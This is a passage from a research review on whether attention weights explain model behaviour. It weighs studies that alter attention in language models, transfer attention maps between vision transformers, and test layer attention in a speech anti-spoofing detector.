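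This experiment, like the uniform baseline, tests retrained models, so an ordinary transformer trained on the same reviews may still depend on the attention it learned.

### Moving attention in a trained language model

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) come closer to testing dependence, and present their work as an extension of the 2019 debate. Without retraining the models, they added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models. At the largest bonus, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. They found no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA, signs of harm in the larger LLaMA, and effects in OPT that roughly cancelled out.

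The tokens themselves could still matter. When Dangal and Shakya replaced the prepositions before a target word in OPT, the word's probability fell by 0.088 on average. At 76% of the distances they tested, the drop was larger than when they replaced the same number of content words. They conclude that such tokens contribute through the computation in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive.

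That is too strong for an intervention this small. A rise of 16% took the average weight in OPT from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a far milder change than a shuffle. They also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, but the predictions that didn't improve involved distances of 40 to 90. The LLaMA results come from two random seeds per model. The study shows that raising attention to a useful kind of token need not improve the output, but it can't show how much the output depends on attention in general.

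### Giving one transformer's attention to another

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide-weight test, using vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. A new student network copied the attention maps of a frozen, pretrained teacher and learned everything else from scratch. The student recovered the full benefit of the teacher's pretraining, which suggested that attention patterns are useful beyond the model that produced them.

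Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* that whether attention transfer helps the student depends on the teacher. They tested 20 teachers from 11 model families, either copying and freezing the teacher's attention parameters or training the student to match its attention maps. Seven families helped the student and four harmed it. With the matching method, the student reached 75.6% accuracy with DeiT as the teacher and 61.7% with DINOv2, compared with 63.1% without a teacher.

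The transfers failed because the four harmful families contain components that the standard student lacks, such as learned factors that rescale each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added the teacher's components to the student, with random starting values, the transfer succeeded for all four. The same components made a student trained without a teacher worse, so they didn't help by themselves. How well a teacher's attention maps located the objects in an image didn't predict which transfers would fail.

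This strengthens the earlier doubt about the guide-weight test. DINOv2's attention worked well in DINOv2 but badly in a network built only slightly differently, and an MLP differs from an LSTM much more than those two networks differ from each other.

### Stable attention that tracks importance in one setting

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested a detector for synthetic speech and replay attacks, in which someone plays back a recording of the real speaker. A pretrained speech transformer processes the audio, and six groups of hand-designed acoustic features attend over 13 of its layers. The attention weights therefore show which layers the detector uses, not which moments in the recording.

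These weights were stable: when Won recomputed the average attention map on 200 random resamplings of the test recordings, the maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.993 with one another. To see whether the weights reflected importance, Won removed one layer at a time from the attention, without retraining, and measured how much the error rate rose. This is close to Serrano and Smith's erasure test. For replay attacks, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more, with a correlation of 0.62 (p = 0.03). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

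A second intervention, removing the whole attention branch, suggests why. It raised the error rate on replay attacks from 2.00% to 2.76% but lowered it on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%. The branch therefore made little useful contribution on synthetic speech for the attention weights to track. Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. This result supports that principle better than their uniform baseline did, because Won tested whether the trained model itself needed attention.

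The positive result is less secure than the contrast suggests. Each correlation is based on 13 layers, and a p-value of 0.03 would not remain significant after a standard correction for running two tests. Won also trained the detector with only one random seed. The stability figure measures only how much the average map changes when the test recordings change, so a retrained detector might rely on different layers.
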